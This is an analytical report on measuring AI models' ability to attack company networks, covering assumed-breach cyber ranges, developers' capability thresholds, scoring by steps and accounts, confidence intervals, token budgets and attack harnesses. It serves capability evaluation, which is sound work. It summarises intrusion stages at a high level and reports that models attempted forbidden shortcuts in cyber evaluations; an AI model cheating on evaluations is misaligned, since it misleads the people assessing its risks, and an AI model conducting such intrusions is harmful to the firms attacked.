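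An assumed-breach test would not detect the help AI could give attackers with phishing or with finding flaws in neglected software. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that AI improves the language of fraudulent messages and lets attackers tailor them to many more companies, so a smaller firm no longer has to be valuable to receive a convincing one. The paper says the immediate danger comes from this scale and credibility, not necessarily from AI that conducts a whole intrusion alone. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that finding a flaw in a program few people use has seldom been worth an attacker's time, but may become so if an agent can do the work cheaply. The attacker can then use the flaw to get into more sensitive systems.

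Anterola and colleagues point out that the expert estimates they use appear to conflict with research on The Last Ones range. The experts estimated that AI helps most with initial access and execution, while the researchers found that models struggled most with lateral movement and getting data out. Both can be true, because a model may help a human attacker a great deal with phishing and still get stuck inside a network when it works alone. The range also could not have shown that initial access was an obstacle, because no model had to attempt it.

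Leaving out entry matters more as models improve. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run. On a network like that, P(D | F) is close to 1, so the chance that a whole attack succeeds is nearly the same as the chance of getting in. A later model could be far better at entry, and therefore far more dangerous, without scoring any higher. AISI plans separate tests of entry from outside.

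### What developers' thresholds require

The results of these tests inform decisions about safeguards. Developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and most define a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must assess a model further or protect it better.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies below, identifies two recurring kinds of cyber threshold in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). One concerns whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other concerns whether AI can carry out an attack from beginning to end without human intervention. The table lists thresholds in force in January 2026, and its last column gives a judgement of what a successful assumed-breach test would add.

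| Developer | Threshold, in brief | What success from inside would show |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network with best-practice protection | The later part of the attack, if the range is protected to that standard |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The later part of an end-to-end operation; little about discovering vulnerabilities, unless the range requires it |
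| Microsoft, "High" | Meaningful help for low-to-medium-skilled attackers with highly disruptive attacks | That the model can do some of the work; not how much better such attackers would do with it |
| Google DeepMind, "Cyber uplift level 1" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | One input to an estimate of harm |
| Amazon | Material help for moderately skilled attackers in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Very little |

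Anthropic's earlier policy described a cyber capability of concern but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues report that the company dropped the category in February 2026. Its policy therefore contained no cyber threshold when Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones that April. The same month, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5, which had completed the range in two of ten attempts, as High and added safeguards.

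Success from inside the network isn't enough to meet a threshold that requires an end-to-end attack, because the model hasn't shown that it can get in. Meta's wording, for example, lists up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password at login, as examples of best-practice protection. Multi-factor authentication is useful largely because it stops an outsider with a stolen password, and an evaluator who grants the model a working session inside the network has already taken it past that defence.

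Failure can be more informative than success. A model that almost never gets from a good foothold to control of the domain can't be a reliable end-to-end attacker on that network, because the whole attack can't succeed more often than the part that follows entry. This holds only if the granted foothold is at least as useful as one the model would have obtained, and the evaluator gave the model suitable tools and a large enough token budget.

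Concluding that a model can't carry out an attack from inside a network requires enough attempts. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. Failure inside the network also can't rule out that a model meets OpenAI's High threshold, because the model could still meet it by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

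Thresholds about help for unskilled attackers require a comparison that an assumed-breach test doesn't make. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, such as a search engine. A model that takes over the domain alone could clearly help a novice who has bought a foothold, but ordinary hacking software might already provide some of that help. The test also misses help with gaining the foothold, such as writing an excellent phishing message, which a model might provide even if it fails to take over the domain alone.

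The Forum advises developers to combine several evaluations because a single result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests testing for particular bottlenecks, including planning attacks, finding previously unknown flaws, writing complex malware, escalating privileges and attacking a hardened target autonomously. An assumed-breach test can contribute direct evidence on escalating privileges and, if the range is hardened, on autonomous attacks.

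Anterola and colleagues would give the test a larger role. They propose that every developer strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The model would have a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. To guard against a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the interval they chose, one completed run is always enough to meet that condition.

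That is a low bar for concluding that a model can carry out a whole attack, but Anterola and colleagues intend it as a minimum tripwire, not as a rule for deciding on release. A developer doesn't need proof that a model can break into a company before taking precautions, particularly when criminals can buy access. The proposal is less useful for reassurance, since a model that never completes the range might still be very good at helping other people break in.

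## Scoring progress towards control of the domain

The tripwire that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on whether a model completes The Last Ones. No model did so before April 2026, so an evaluator who recorded only completions would have given every earlier model a zero, whether it stopped at the second step or the thirtieth. Similarly, a firm that hears only that human testers failed to reach the administrators' accounts doesn't know what to repair. Evaluators therefore also count smaller gains.

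| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Who usually judges it | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full completion | Attempts that reach the goal, such as a protected database or an administrator's account | A program, if success leaves a clear trace; otherwise a person reading the logs | How far the failed attempts got |
| Steps | Stages finished along a route that the builders laid out | The builders define the steps; a program or a person checks them | How hard each step is, and progress along other routes |
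| Milestones | Groups of steps that end in a significant gain | The same as for steps | Progress between one milestone and the next |
| Accounts compromised | Accounts that the model can use | Experienced testers | What the accounts allow an attacker to do |
| Leads | Promising weaknesses that the model noted but did not exploit | Experienced testers | Whether the weaknesses would have worked |
| Time | Hours the attempt took, or hours a human expert would need | A clock for the first; experts, often by estimate, for the second | How reliable the model is |
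| Cost | The price of the model's tokens | The provider's bill | The work of the people who run and check the test |

### Accounts and leads on a public practice network

Happe and Cito scored progress by counting accounts and leads. They ran the first version of their experiment in January 2025, using OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to write the commands. Their target, Game of Active Directory, has three domains. They told the model that its ultimate goal was to control the domain.

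Professional testers read the logs and counted the compromised accounts and the leads. They counted an account as compromised only if the model had obtained its readable password or successfully used a stolen substitute for it. A lead was something concrete in the model's plan that it had not yet followed up, such as limited access to a database server.

Each run lasted up to two hours. Happe and Cito kept adding runs until two in a row produced no new account and no new lead, which happened after six runs. This rule saves money but can miss rarer successes. An attack that the model could manage in one run out of ten would be absent from all six runs 53% of the time.

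| Run | Accounts compromised | Open leads at the end | Invalid commands | Cost of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 38.3% | $18.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 45.7% | $9.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 37.8% | $25.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 31.9% | $35.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 27.5% | $16.89 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 34.7% | $32.93 |
| Average | 1.8 | 6.5 | 35.9% | $23.16 |

Every run captured at least one account, but Happe and Cito report none that took control of a domain. The number of accounts captured is a poor guide to how close a run came, because each account adds one to the score regardless of the access it gives. Three clerks' accounts might open the same few shared folders, while a single help-desk account might let an attacker reset an administrator's password.

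The 11 captures in the table also involved only five different accounts, since several runs captured the same ones. This affects the cost per account. Happe and Cito calculated it for each run and averaged the six results to get $17.47, so an expensive run that captured one account counts as much as a cheap run that captured three. Dividing the total cost of about $139 by all 11 captures gives $12.63. Dividing it by the five different accounts gives $27.79, which is closer to what a client who paid for all six runs would care about.

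All three figures cover only tokens, not the time of the testers who read the model's logs. Happe and Cito compare the average of $11.58 an hour with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing companies typically charge, but hourly rates are of little use without knowing how much gets done in an hour, and no human testers attacked the same network under the same limits.

More than a third of the model's commands were invalid, usually because it named a missing program or used the wrong options. The model often corrected its commands after receiving an error message. The run with the most invalid commands captured two accounts at the lowest total cost, while the run with the fewest captured one. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that an attack can progress despite a high error rate.

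Leads are harder to interpret. A model that ends a run with eight leads may have explored the network well or failed to follow anything through. The model in Happe and Cito's experiment sometimes did the latter. In every run, it got stuck on at least one idea and kept assigning itself the same task, often more than five times in a row, instead of pursuing other leads. Exploiting a lead removes it from the list, so a better attacker could finish with fewer.

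Happe and Cito later extended the experiment to five model set-ups, with six runs of two hours each. The set-ups were GPT-4o alone and DeepSeek-V3, which both answer without extended reasoning; Qwen3, a small model that anyone can download; Gemini 2.5 Flash; and the original pairing of o1 and GPT-4o. According to a post for netidee, an Austrian funding programme for internet projects, reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem before answering, did much better.

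The later version added a third category, the "almost-there" attack, which would have succeeded with a minimal change. The testers could replay attacks on the practice network to check their judgements, and they worked from a list of eight kinds of near miss. In one, the model chose a suitable attack but aimed it at the wrong server. In another, it listed accounts whose descriptions contained passwords but missed the passwords. These failures suggest that a slightly better model could do much more damage, which a count of accounts would not reveal.

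One item on the list had more to do with the target than the model. A model had prepared a phishing campaign that could not have succeeded, because the practice network had no outgoing mail server and no real employees to reply. According to a later report by netidee, a newer model in an updated version of the same harness was reliably taking over one or two of the three domains for less than two euros by spring 2026.

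### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

Game of Active Directory has many possible routes, and its makers keep adding weaknesses, so Happe and Cito had no fixed path to measure progress against. AISI designed The Last Ones with a fixed path of 32 steps across four smaller networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model starts with no credentials.

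McFadyen and colleagues explain that the steps form nine milestones and that the final objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. Completing the range is therefore not quite the same as compromising the domain. An attacker with a database manager's account might be able to copy the data without controlling the domain, and one who controls the domain might still have to find the database.

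Milestones average between three and four steps each. They make a score easier to understand if each one stands for a recognisable gain, such as access to another part of the network. But they are coarser than steps, because a model that stops just short of a milestone gets the same score as one that stopped right after the previous milestone, although it may have done several hours' more work.

AISI published most of the results below. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens, and scores depend heavily on that limit.

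| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given in these reports | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given in these reports | 6 of 10 |

CAISI reported that the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps by July 2026, and that the best completion results were six and seven out of ten.

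An average can make a few complete attacks look like steady progress across all attempts. AISI reported that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6. Over ten attempts, that is about 220 steps, and the three completed attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven must have averaged about 17.7 steps, less than two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the improvement therefore came from the three completed attempts.

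The averages for Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 differ by one step, but Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and Opus 4.6 never did. That one completion matters more than the average for deciding whether a model is capable of the whole attack at all. It is weak evidence about the completion rate, which is needed to estimate how much harm thousands of attempts would cause.

Another way to report results is to count the networks on which models succeed. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to …* (2025) describes Incalmo, software that turns a model's choice of broad actions into commands. With it, models achieved at least some of the attack goals on nine of ten test networks, and smaller models achieved all the goals on five. The two counts use different standards for success, and neither is a completion rate for repeated attempts on one network.

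Evaluators also need to review the transcripts before accepting a completion as genuine, because AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models attempted forbidden shortcuts in all its cyber evaluations.

### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts at a long attack are expensive, but ten is a small sample. Statisticians express the uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For a share *p* of successes in *n* attempts, the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler methods with small samples, runs between

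(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three completions in ten give an interval from about 11% to 60%. Six in ten give 31% to 83%. The first version of Mythos Preview could thus have had a true completion rate of 50%, and so could the later one.

Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the results directly. The two versions completed nine of their 20 attempts between them, split six to three. If they were equally good, chance alone would split nine completions at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, which is too often to treat the gap as proof of improvement. An evaluator would need roughly 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

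AISI found that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete. This is further, independent evidence that the later version was better.

The two reported results for GPT-5.5 differ by one attempt. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder both reported two completions in ten, while AISI's later post gave three in ten without explaining the change. The interval for two in ten runs from about 6% to 51%, so both results are compatible with almost the same set of true rates. One attempt is too little evidence to rank GPT-5.5 below the first version of Mythos Preview on the earlier figure, or level with it on the later one.

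Sample sizes also vary within AISI's charts. For some older models, the average comes from 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. A bend in the line there may reflect the smaller sample rather than a change in the model's performance.

### What a completion rate implies about single steps

A completion rate of 30% sounds low, but on a long chain it seems to require very reliable work. If the 32 steps were equally hard and success at one had no effect on the others, a model that succeeded at each step with probability *r* would complete the range with probability *r*³². Setting that equal to 0.30 gives

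r = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

or about 96% reliability per step. A completion rate of 60% would need 98.4%. On this view, cutting the failure rate at each step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the number of complete attacks, so small improvements in a model could cause sudden jumps in its score.

But the steps are not equally hard. They include looking around the network, stealing credentials and taking apart a program to find out how it works. Suppose a model always succeeds at 31 of the steps and succeeds at the remaining one 30% of the time. It too would complete 30% of its attempts. Only improvement at that one step could raise its completion rate, which would reach 100% if the model always succeeded there.

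Opus 4.6's results weakly suggest that some later steps were harder for it than the earlier ones. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each one about 95% of the time and complete about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, but a model with that completion rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

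The steps are also not independent. A password found at step 5 may be needed at step 20, and a wrong conclusion in the model's notes can mislead it for hours. All the steps draw on the same token budget, so a model that uses many tokens on early steps has fewer left for later ones. The model can also try a step many times, so even if the 96% were correct, it would be the chance of eventually getting past a step, and the model might fail at most of its individual tries.

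The number of steps depends on how finely the builders divide the attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The later version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, which by the same calculation means about 84% reliability per step, compared with 98% on The Last Ones. The lower figure may only mean that each step in Cooling Tower contains more work, so step counts from different ranges shouldn't be compared.

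### Skills that a fixed order can hide

Cooling Tower is also an example of a range where the skill an evaluator wants to measure comes late in the route. An attacker has to get through ordinary office-type systems before reaching the industrial control systems, which run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Specialists call these systems operational technology to distinguish them from office computers.

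The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the office part. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An attempt that ends in the office part provides no evidence about what the model would have done with the equipment.

The chance of completing both parts is the product of the chances of completing each, as with entry and takeover. A model with a 5% chance in the first part and a 90% chance in the second would complete 4.5% of its attempts, so it would probably have no successes in ten attempts. The same is true of a model with the opposite strengths, but the two models would need quite different precautions. The first model could be very useful to an attacker who already had a connection to the industrial systems.

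Success is easier to interpret. If the later version's true completion rate is 30%, its chance of completing each part must be at least 30%. But its success doesn't show which skill improved since the earlier version. The earlier version might already have been able to handle the industrial systems, and the later one might have become better only at the office part.

An evaluator could estimate performance on the industrial part separately by starting some attempts at the boundary between the two parts. But these attempts would lack some of the difficulty of a long attack, because the model would start with a clean set of notes and an unused token budget. The evaluator would therefore still need attempts that start from the beginning.

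A fixed order can also undercount a model that finds a route the builders didn't expect. If the model reaches the database by skipping ten steps, an evaluator has to decide whether to credit it with 32 steps or 22. Full credit better reflects the danger, since skipping steps doesn't reduce the harm to the victim, but a lower score may better reflect the skills the model has shown. Whether the model completed the attack doesn't depend on how skipped steps are scored, which is a good reason to report completion alongside the step count.

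### Human hours and the model's bill

AISI's estimate of about 20 expert hours for The Last Ones is easier to picture than "32 steps", but it may be inaccurate. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter, self-contained hacking tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It warns that estimates can be too high or too low, and that even a measured time depends on which expert did the work.

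The time estimated for a whole network also depends on whether the imagined expert already knows the route. An expert who knows it could finish much sooner than one who has to find it and runs into several dead ends. A published time is most useful when the evaluator specifies which case it represents and how much the experts' estimates varied.

We also can't convert steps into hours by simple division. If the 20 hours were spread evenly, each step would take about 37 minutes, and Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would represent ten hours of expert work. If the later steps are slower, those 16 might represent only four or five hours. Difficulty for a person may also differ from difficulty for a model, as AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

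Estimates of human time should also be reported with a success rate. AISI defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in expert hours, that it can complete with a stated reliability, often 80%. AISI had only two ranges when it published the method, so it doesn't calculate time horizons from them. The later version of Mythos Preview completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, but only in six of its ten attempts. Saying that it can do 20 hours of expert work would leave out the four failures.

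Comparing models by cost has a similar problem. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 but got less far than any of the others, so its low price is an advantage only if repeated attempts eventually succeed.

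AISI compared the costs of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 more fairly on its shorter tasks by including only those that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The same comparison isn't possible on The Last Ones because neither model completed it.

If a model completes a range in some of its attempts, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate. At $85 an attempt and a completion rate of 30%, one success would cost about $283. But if the 30% came from ten attempts, the interval of 11% to 60% would put the cost between about $140 and $790. A reasonable comparison between two models needs 40 attempts with each, which would cost $3,400 per model in tokens, plus the cost of paying people to read the transcripts.

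## How token budgets and agent software change the score

The $85 behind that estimate pays for 100 million tokens, and a lower token limit would have changed the scores. No model that AISI had tested by mid-2026 could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about how spending affects test results. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, both Mythos Preview and far weaker models would have had a completion rate of zero.

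The harness can matter as much as the token budget. A model that found a password three hours ago can use it only if the harness has kept a record of it. A range score therefore measures a model, a harness and a budget together. "Opus 4.6 averages 16 steps" is shorthand for "Opus 4.6, in AISI's harness and with up to 100 million tokens, averages 16 steps".

### Progress on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens

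AISI records how many of the 32 steps each attempt has completed at each token count, then averages the attempts. One long attempt therefore also gives a result for every smaller budget, as long as the model doesn't pace itself to fit the limit. The tokens a model reads count towards the limit, so a model that rereads 100,000 tokens of history before each command would be able to run only about 1,000 commands with a budget of 100 million tokens.

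The first version of Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to gain more beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues later applied a formal test to five models, including the later version of Mythos Preview. They calculated

g = (y(100M) − y(50M)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the average share of the steps completed within the stated number of tokens. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. They treated a curve as level if g was below one percentage point.

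The average number of steps completed was still rising for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex, but had levelled off for Sonnet 4.5 and the later Mythos Preview, probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, though short of all 32 steps. Since completed attempts can't gain any more steps, its flat average suggests that the unfinished attempts had stopped making progress. For that version, AISI would probably have learned more from running extra attempts than from raising the token limit.

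"Still rising" is also weaker than it sounds, because McFadyen and colleagues had only five attempts per model. If one attempt gained one step during the second 50 million tokens, the average rose by 0.6 percentage points and g came to about 2.1, twice the threshold.

### What larger budgets reveal on other tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had made the general case for larger budgets in March 2026. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private hacking tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of command and response. They compared models released in November 2025 with older ones.

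The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times those typical in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Another 25 points at the same pace would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

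AISI and Irregular ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely. They also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harnesses, although newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness.

*More compute, more capability* reports that the 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 expert hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less, so a larger budget also makes progress appear faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

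A low token limit cuts off long tasks first. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew roughly as the time a human takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. On that pattern, a 20-hour attack needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A one-hour task takes millions of tokens, so the 30 million that models needed for The Last Ones is roughly as expected.

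METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, suggests that a raw score is fine when spending beyond a reasonable budget barely changes it. When extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to take that spending into account. This is clearly the case for most models on The Last Ones.

### The budget of a real attacker

A client who hires human testers budgets in days and fees. Happe and Cito quote $100 to $300 an hour for testing companies, so the 20 expert hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones would cost $2,000 to $6,000. The same money would pay for 23 to 70 attempts by Opus 4.6. But none of that model's ten attempts completed the attack, so the client might get many partial attacks and no full one.

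Other published token bills are also modest:

- On AISI's shorter tasks, with the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.
- Most of Irregular's tasks cost up to $20 per attempt, and a few hard ones approached $100.
- RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude models solved all of the research organisation's CTF challenges for less than $20 in total, with little guidance.
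- When AISI tested its own research platform, one model found a multi-step attack on other users' data for under £150.

Like Happe and Cito's figures, these bills leave out people's time. In the platform test, AISI's most experienced engineers had to pick out the important reports, and source code review took more human time than any other method.

Evaluators limit token budgets mainly to keep costs down. They pay for many tasks, many models and repeated attempts, while an attacker may care about only one firm. An attacker who spent $10,000 on that firm could buy about 12 billion tokens at Opus 4.6's rate, nearly 120 times AISI's limit. Models can make use of very large budgets on some tasks. AISI cites a software-rebuilding test in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. But the later Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones well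 before 1 billion tokens, so evaluators can't assume that scores will keep rising with the budget.

A gang that attacks hundreds of firms is concerned instead with the cost of each success. Irregular proposes calculating this at several budgets. Suppose an attempt costs $20 with 25 million tokens, $40 with 50 million and $80 with 100 million, and succeeds 0%, 20% and 30% of the time. These figures are invented and assume that every attempt uses its whole budget. Each success would cost an average of $200 at the middle budget and about $267 at the largest. The gang would prefer the middle budget, but an evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do would need the largest.

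No single token limit can represent both well-funded attackers and people with few resources. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve, because the high end is informative about the first group and the low end about the second. The curve should include prices and a date, since the same number of tokens will cost less as prices fall.

Even then, the comparison with money can mislead. An evaluator rebuilds the range before each attempt, so each of the 23 attempts starts fresh. But an attacker who fails against a real company may have to continue in a network whose owners now know about the intrusion.

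### The same model in different software

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks 18 models, but the firm's own follow-up test called the ranking into question. Its index averages a score for finding software flaws and a score for progress through an attack on a company network. To isolate the model's own ability, Booz Allen let each model send commands to an attacking machine and gave it no other supporting software. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Booz Allen then reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when paired with an attack harness.

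The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* described this as closing a 67-point gap. That goes further than the evidence, because Booz Allen gives no score, number of attempts or budget for the comparison. Sonnet 5's index of 13 is the average of its scores of 27 for the attack and 0 for finding flaws. If the harness raised only the attack score, even to Mythos's 86, Sonnet 5's index would be 43, which would put it fourth and still far below the 80 needed to close the gap.

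Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in readers concluding that cheap models are dangerous too, because it published the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The finding may still be true, but this interest is a reason to want the missing numbers.

A second comparison is more detailed but has a similar conflict of interest. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested nine models on Game of Active Directory, the practice network that Happe and Cito used. All nine ran in NeuroSploit, a harness that dos Santos wrote, and three of them, all from Anthropic, also attacked the network without it. The study scored how many of 14 kinds of planted weakness each model confirmed.

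| Model | Kinds of weakness confirmed, with and without the harness | Time to control all three domains, with and without | Tokens, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% and 54% | 134 minutes and over 400 | 13.9 million and 25.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% and 39% | 152 minutes and over 480 | 16.4 million and 28.2 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% and 21% | 182 minutes and not within eight hours | 20.8 million and 30.7 million |

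A run with the harness cost between $72 and $125, depending on the model. A run of Opus 4.8 without it cost $149. Dos Santos estimates that a junior human tester would take 8 to 16 hours and cost $1,200 to $2,400 at $150 an hour, but calls the figure illustrative.

The difference is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its size is less certain. The paper gives the number of runs without the harness as three per model in one place and nine in another. The scoring also rewards finding many of the weaknesses that NeuroSploit's author knew were there, whereas a real attacker needs only one route.

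The nine models all scored between 96% and 100%, too close to the maximum for the test to show how much they differ. Dos Santos nevertheless concludes from these scores that the harness matters more than the model. The models' times varied more, from 118 to 182 minutes.

In the table, the harness also seems to matter less for newer models, adding 75 percentage points for Opus 4.6, 61 for Opus 4.7 and 46 for Opus 4.8. Later results fit that pattern. When Booz Allen (2026) extended its index to 30 models in October, still without additional software, Claude Opus 5 took full administrative control in every attempt, with or without starting credentials. A harness can't improve on that success rate, though it might still save time or money.

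NeuroSploit can't be credited with the whole improvement since Happe and Cito's first experiment, in which no run took control of a domain. Dos Santos also tested much newer models, gave them an ordinary user's account to start from and allowed them eight hours instead of two.

### What a comparable score has to state

Evaluators who publish a range score need to give enough detail for someone else to match the conditions:

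- **The model:** its exact version, and whether its safeguards were active. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused Booz Allen's attack requests in October, while CAISI tested American models with system-level safeguards disabled.
- **The harness:** its name and version, who built it, and whether the builders already knew the target network.
- **The limits:** tokens, turns, hours and money, including whichever one usually ended the attempts.
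- **The attempts:** how many there were, whether the score is an average or the best result, and what feedback the model received.
- **The start:** the position, credentials and information granted, since hints alone raised the best score in the Fudan study by almost 15 percentage points.

Evaluators may count tokens differently, so comparing their token limits requires care. Opus 4.6 cost about $3.50 per million tokens in dos Santos's study and about $0.85 in AISI's range. One likely reason is that the totals contain different proportions of text read and text written, which developers price differently. If so, "20 million tokens" could mean quite different amounts of work in the two tests.

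Even when every other condition is matched, the evaluator must choose a harness. Using one simple harness for all models allows a fair comparison, but it understates what a determined attacker could do with any of them. Using the best available harness for each model gives a closer estimate of the real danger, but a higher score may then reflect a better harness rather than a better model. An evaluator who wants both to compare models and to estimate the danger has to publish both scores, each as a curve over the same range of token budgets.

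## Target networks with stronger defences

Two evaluators could match all of those conditions and still get very different scores, because one target network may be much easier to take over than another. The difficulty depends on whether the builders planted a route to the goal, how well they secured everything else, and whether anyone notices the attack and responds.

### With and without a planted route

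If testers plant a route through the network, a failure is easier to interpret. They know a way through existed, so the cause must be the model, its harness or its budget.

The drawback is that builders plant weaknesses they already know how to exploit, so the model faces a problem designed to be solvable, which may also resemble exercises in its training data. Weaknesses in a real company's network come from old software, hurried changes and forgotten accounts, and they may not combine into a route an intruder can follow.

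If the builders plant no vulnerabilities, a success is stronger evidence of skill, because the model has found a route that they missed or failed to close. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may have lacked the skill, or the network may have had no usable route, and the evaluator can't tell which until some attacker gets through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range, but two newer models solved it, so a route existed and Sol had not managed to find or follow it.

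### Detection and response in a human test

In a red-team exercise, what the defenders noticed, when they noticed it and what they did matter as much as how far the testers got.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacks organisations at their request and publishes some of the results. OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* describes an assessment of a large organisation with sites across the United States. CISA's red team first tried to get into the network and stay there undetected, then tried to provoke a response from the organisation's people, processes or technology.

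The American Hospital Association's *Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023) reports the outcome. The team got in, moved between sites and reached machines next to the organisation's sensitive business systems. Multi-factor authentication kept the team out of one of those systems. The team had a workable plan for attacking another but ran out of time. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, but the defenders detected nothing during the assessment, even when the team was trying to set off a response.

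One sensitive system withstood the attack, and the team ran out of time on another. The detection result makes this much more worrying for a manager, who might otherwise be fairly relieved, because a criminal whom nobody has noticed doesn't have to stop when the assessment period ends.

Defenders can also notice an attack and fail to stop it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes what both the red team and the defenders did at another critical infrastructure organisation. The red team took control of the organisation's domain and reached several sensitive business systems. The defenders spotted some of this activity, but they were slow to act on the malicious network traffic and did not challenge the team's presence on Windows machines. They had relied too heavily on detection software on individual machines.

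In an assessment of a federal agency, CISA also measured how long an intruder could remain on the network, then worked with the agency's staff to improve how they detect, respond to and search for intruders. Executive Gov reports that in an August 2026 advisory, based on assessments of two more organisations, CISA stressed good processes and communication for noticing threats early.

If CISA had used an ordinary AI range's scoring, the 2023 team would have received partial credit and the 2024 team nearly full marks. The organisation could not have used either score to decide whether to spend its money on better alarms or on people who act on them.

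### Ranges where nobody is watching

AISI's early ranges measured only how far a model got. In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

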